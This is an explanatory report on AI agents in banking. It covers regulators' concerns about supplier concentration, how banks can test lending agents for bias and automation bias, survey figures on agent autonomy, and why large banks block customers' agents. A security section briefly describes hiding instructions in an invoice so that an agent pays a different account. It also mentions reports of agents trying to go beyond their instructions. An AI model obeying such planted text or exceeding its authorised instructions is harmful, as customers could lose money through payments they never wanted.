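The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, has focused more on dependence on suppliers than on wrongly refused borrowers. Its *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) includes a case study on how authorities can monitor the concentration of AI providers. The FSB found that a few companies supply the specialized hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models behind generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*.

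The FSB also called supplier dependence and market correlations "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data are scarce, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which its chair, Andrew Bailey, dealt mainly with the cyber risks of the most advanced models and asked financial institutions to make sure their critical suppliers are resilient. A change at one supplier that made hundreds of lenders slightly worse at reading tax returns could go unnoticed for much longer than an outage.

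### What a bank could catch before launch

Shadow mode is well suited to finding unequal treatment if the bank does more than compare approval rates. If about half of applicants get loans, a bank would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point gap in approval rates. A small lender may never have that many. American lenders also generally can't collect data on applicants' race except for mortgages, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*.

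Rerunning each application with only the name or writing style changed is much more efficient. Nobody's loan depends on the answers, and rerunning the unchanged file a few times shows how much of the difference is noise. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that the agent would probably treat such a file as ordinary work. Asked to explain in their own words what a single application was for, models almost never described it as a test of bias, although they usually recognized the test when identical applicants were compared side by side.

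Automation bias is harder to find at this stage, because in shadow mode staff still decide without relying on the agent. It appears after launch, once reviewers are used to an agent that is usually right. A bank could measure it within weeks by adding files with known mistakes to the review queue and counting how many reviewers catch. It would need to ensure that those files can't lead to real loans or refusals.

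A bank can partly test for shared errors by running agents built on different language models over the same files. If they make the same mistakes, adding a second model as a check won't give much protection. But the bank can't see which of its refused applicants other lenders also refused. A regulator or credit bureau would have to combine records from many lenders to find those shared refusals. Bad loans eventually show up as missed payments, but if every lender refuses a sound firm, the refusals may not appear as mistakes in anyone's records.

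## How close are banks to becoming agent-first?

Financial firms now use AI agents widely, but very few let them make final decisions about customers. In the autumn of 2026, large American and British banks began blocking AI agents sent by customers.

### How much agents may decide

The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports their answers.

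| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act, but need a person's approval for some steps | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The last row amounts to about two firms, but agents affect customers at more firms than that. For example, a lender using the bakery's loan flow would probably belong in the second row because fixed rules and a statistical model make the decision, even though the agent's figures can change the result.

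In the same survey, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting their plans for the next year. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents by June and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, CIO Dive reports. This seems to contradict the British survey, but the difference may be mostly in how "autonomy" is defined. If it includes acting within preset rules or with approval for some steps, between 58% and 88% of the British firms with agents would qualify, depending on how much the groups in the table overlap.

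Large banks' own practices also suggest caution. In 2025, ECB Banking Supervision found in workshops with 13 banks that a "human in the loop" remained central to their use of AI in credit scoring. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs don't let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Financial Times report. Trading differs from lending, but Goldman hasn't adopted for its own trades the kind of autonomy its asset managers are investing in.

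Some banks have gone further with checks on new customers. The University of Wollongong describes a McKinsey case study of a global bank that set up ten teams of agents to handle new customers' applications from start to finish. The agents checked government registries, verified identities and screened for sanctions.

Insurers appear to be at an earlier stage. In a survey by Sapiens, which sells them software, 87% called agentic AI a priority but only 16% had adopted it, according to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026).

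Bankers expect this to change, though more slowly than Wehmeyer does, who told PYMNTS that 2026 is the year AI comes to financial services. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders for the software companies SAS and Microsoft, in which 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Only 18% had fully working controls for AI, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits. SAS benefits from both findings because it sells software for these problems, but a bank with no defined way to switch off a model is clearly not ready to let an agent approve loans overnight.

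### Are small banks ahead?

Wehmeyer told PYMNTS that a bank's readiness for AI has little to do with its size. Some of the largest banks hesitate, while some community banks and credit unions have adopted AI aggressively after moving their systems to the cloud.

In the British survey, by contrast, the ten firms with the most AI made up about 5% of respondents but had 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The law firm concludes that the largest firms are moving fastest.

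Wehmeyer could still be right, because a large bank has more of every kind of software. A credit union with one agent that prepares all its business loans may be closer to agent-first than a bank with 500 AI systems and none in lending. The survey is also British, while Wehmeyer was describing Taktile's customers. A proper test would compare the share of loans that agents handle at small and large banks, but neither source gives those figures.

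Wehmeyer's evidence is weak, however. PYMNTS names no community bank or credit union that has done this, and none of the four customers in Taktile's June announcement is one. His claim is believable for a few institutions, but there is little reason to think small banks in general are ahead.

Small institutions may also find it harder to check what they buy. In the British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers. For those, most depended on the supplier's assurances and the contract. A large bank can assign its own engineers to retest a supplier's agent, but a small credit union may have to rely on what the supplier tells it.

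### Forty-year-old systems

Wehmeyer's remark about the cloud probably explains more than size does. Every bank has a core system, the software that records its accounts, balances and loans. PYMNTS's *Banks Add AI Agents, Keep Their 40-Year-Old Cores* (2026) reports that many cores are up to 40 years old, and that replacing one can take years and cost millions.

An agent can read a tax return even if the bank's core banking system is old, but the old core can slow the steps before and after. The agent may need the applicant's payment history, which the core might release only in an overnight file. Once the flow approves the loan, someone may have to type the terms into the core before the money can move, so a decision that took five minutes could lead to a payment two days later.

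Most suppliers add agents without replacing banks' core systems. Sutherland and FlowX.AI offer more than 220 ready-made agents that run on top of existing systems. FlowX.AI says a European lender, which it didn't name, cut manual handoffs in its credit process by 80%. Kastle, a start-up that raised $24 million in September, calls its agents an "action layer" and lets banks give them more permissions as they prove reliable. Its collections agent can process payments but can't reverse them.

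That limit is sensible, but it also shows that such agents are still far from running a bank. Working around the core also adds work, because the bank has to test each connection again whenever the core or the agent changes. A bank of any size can skip much of this work if it has already modernized.

### The customer's agent at the door

If banks become "agentic first and API first", as Wehmeyer expects, they could end up as infrastructure behind customers' agents. The customer would talk only to an assistant, which would choose where to keep the money and where to apply for loans. The bank would still hold the deposits and make the loans, but it would no longer control what the customer sees.

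Banks' own assistants are making steady progress. In the British survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing customer trials with the FCA in December 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

Banks have been much less receptive to assistants from outside. In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, a personal assistant promoted as able to shop and pay bills for its users. Some customers gave such assistants their banking passwords, and the largest American banks responded in October. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes each bank's response.

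| Bank | Outside agents that log in as the customer | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Read-only data through approved connections |
| Citigroup | Blocks them | Limited read-only data through approved connections |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks them, 10 to 20 times a week | A controlled connection that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | Doesn't block them outright | Use at the customer's own risk, under terms effective November 24 |

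British banks followed in November. DonanımHaber's *İngiltere'nin en büyük bankaları AI ajanlarını yasakladı*, a Turkish report, names HSBC and Barclays among the banks that don't let AI agents into customer accounts. They fear that an agent could make transactions the customer never wanted, and that the bank would have to pay because nobody has settled who is liable. People close to the FCA said it was letting the banks decide on access for now.

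### Why banks keep agents out

The security argument is strong. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank, so it can do everything the customer can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. A fraudster could also hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a line in an invoice telling it to pay a different account.

So far, though, the harm is mostly hypothetical. The news site Axios reported that some agents had tried to go beyond their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there were no confirmed reports of customers losing money. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Morgan Stanley began blocking agents even though a spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen any rogue ones on its systems.

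Banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while alternatives pay from 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 in a checking account earns about $10 a year and could earn at least $330 elsewhere. Most people don't bother to move the money, but an agent could do it every night. According to one estimate in the National Law Review article, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

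JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. A bank's own tool avoids the password problem, but it also lets the bank choose where the money goes. That makes it harder to take the banks' security argument against outside agents entirely at face value.

### The case for letting them in

The best argument for access is that it would benefit customers. According to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), the FCA's Mills Review, published in July, said agents acting within agreed limits could help with old problems such as people rarely switching to better products. The review also warned of opaque pricing and personalized manipulation.

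To address the security problem, Meta is developing Poppy, a protocol that would let companies know when a personal agent is acting for a customer. A bank needs to know this, but it would also need to know what the customer had authorized and how to stop the agent if it went further.

One solution is the trading app Robinhood's accounts for agents, which hold separate funds and have spending limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. If a customer puts $500 in such an account, a bad decision by the agent can't empty the rest of their savings, but the customer still bears the loss.

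Agents have already made payments without a shared password. In March 2026, an agent chose a merchant and bought a book with a live Visa credential. Banco Santander called the purchase Europe's first complete payment by an agent, according to Callsign (2026), a company that sells identity checks.

Public demand exists but is limited. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Giving AI Credit* reports that 63% of 2,304 Americans surveyed would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it submit an application, even with their final approval. KPMG cites a survey for the Mills Review in which just 20% of British adults said they would use AI that acts autonomously.

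The blocks stop agents from logging in to existing accounts and moving money, but they are less of an obstacle to Taktile's kind of lending. An agent comparing ten lenders for a bakery doesn't need to log in or move money. It could collect the bakery's bank transactions through the read-only connections that most of these banks still allow, and send them to each lender with an application. Lenders still need an API for such applications and a reliable way to confirm that the bakery's owner sent the agent.

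In the United States, the read-only route also depends on an unfinished rule. The CFPB's October 2024 open banking rule would have required banks to share customers' data for free, but a court blocked its enforcement and the bureau is rewriting it. If banks can charge for each request, an agent that checks ten lenders every week could become expensive. In Britain, the FCA plans a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability.

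Smaller banks may be the first to let in customers' agents. A large bank with billions in cheap deposits has a lot to lose from an assistant that looks for better rates, while a small bank that pays 4% would want the assistant to find it. If this guess is right, Wehmeyer's point about small banks applies more strongly to customers' agents than to internal decisions.

### Who else wants the work

Taktile's competitors differ mainly in what they own, such as the credit score, the core system, the data or the language model. Taktile has to connect to most of these or buy them.

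Many banks already use software from established suppliers such as SAS and FICO. A bank that runs its credit rules on one of these systems can add an agent to it without moving the rules to Taktile. FICO also owns the credit score that many American lenders use, so Taktile's customers may still depend on FICO after choosing Taktile's platform.

The start-up Saris has focused on the systems lending staff already use. It raised $28.8 million in June to sell agents to banks and credit unions and to improve its connections to Fiserv, Encompass and MeridianLink, according to PYMNTS's *Saris Raises $28 Million to Bring Agentic AI to Banking*. Saris doesn't own those systems, but good connections to them could win over a credit union that doesn't want its staff to use another interface.

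Stitch, a Riyadh company founded in 2022, wants to replace banks' core systems instead. In November it launched agents for onboarding, credit decisions and collections that act directly on its own core system. Stitch (2026) argues that agents added on top of old software work from incomplete copies of the bank's records. Using Stitch's system would spare staff from retyping approved loans, but the bank must first replace its core, an expensive step that most banks are trying to avoid.

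Identity-check companies such as Trulioo have their own data. In July, Trulioo launched an agent that traces a company's owners using registries and ownership records it collected over more than 15 years. Trulioo (2026) says that in the hardest markets, where registries alone give usable ownership data for well under 5% of businesses, its agent raised coverage to above 90%. But a business counts as covered if the agent named at least one owner. Coverage doesn't measure whether the agent named the right owner or whether it missed others, which Taktile's UBO-Bench does measure.

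The AI laboratories control the language models that Taktile's agents depend on. Anthropic, Allianz's partner, has sold a version of Claude for financial firms since 2025. A laboratory can change its prices or retire a model, and it sees new models before Taktile does. Taktile can switch laboratories if one becomes a problem, but switching wouldn't protect it if they all sold to banks. The laboratories also reach consumers directly. More than 28 million British adults used AI tools to help manage their money, according to a 2025 Lloyds study cited by KPMG. If banks become infrastructure behind assistants, those assistants will probably come from companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta.

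A large bank's own engineers may be Taktile's toughest competition. Most banks in the ECB's workshops relied on in-house systems for both credit and fraud, and used outside suppliers selectively. Taktile's best argument against all these rivals is that it works with many models and data suppliers.

### What happens to the staff

Taktile says agents will free employees for higher-value work. Saris makes a similar promise, and its chief executive, Danial Jameel, said the best institutions "won't replace people". The Next Web was sceptical because companies in technology and other industries had already used agents to cut jobs, but it gave no example from a bank.

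Whether the promise holds depends on how much new business there is. Suppose a bank has 100 analysts, and agents let each of them process five times as many small-business loans, as Taktile advertises. The bank still needs all 100 if it makes five times as many loans, but only 30 if its lending grows by half. The other 70 could call on customers or investigate difficult cases, but only if the bank thinks that work is worth their salaries.

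The customer stories are mostly about jobs that companies didn't create. Greenlight Rent, for example, avoided the 40 hires its co-founder had considered, and Trulioo promises that customers can enter new markets without adding staff. Nobody loses a job in these cases, so the effect would appear as fewer openings for claims handlers and compliance analysts, not as announced job cuts.

Announced job cuts are also a poor measure of what AI has done. ABN AMRO, the Dutch bank that tested Taktile, said in November 2025 that it would cut 5,200 jobs by 2028. The Taktile pilot can't have caused that plan, because it tested changes to credit policy and the bank published the results a year later. Commonwealth Bank of Australia blamed AI when it announced 45 call-centre redundancies in 2025, but it reversed them within weeks and admitted that it still needed the staff.

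To show that agents caused a staff cut, a bank would have to publish how many people a team had and how many cases it handled, before and after it adopted agents. It would also have to separate the effect of agents from that of mergers, outsourcing and falling demand. Taktile's headline results are in percentages, hours and dollars, so they don't show whether its customers moved people to better work or needed fewer of them.

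Junior staff are probably the most exposed, because spreading accounts and clearing routine alerts are common first jobs. Analysts also learn from this work what suspicious accounts look like. A bank that stops hiring for it will need another way to train the people who check its agents.
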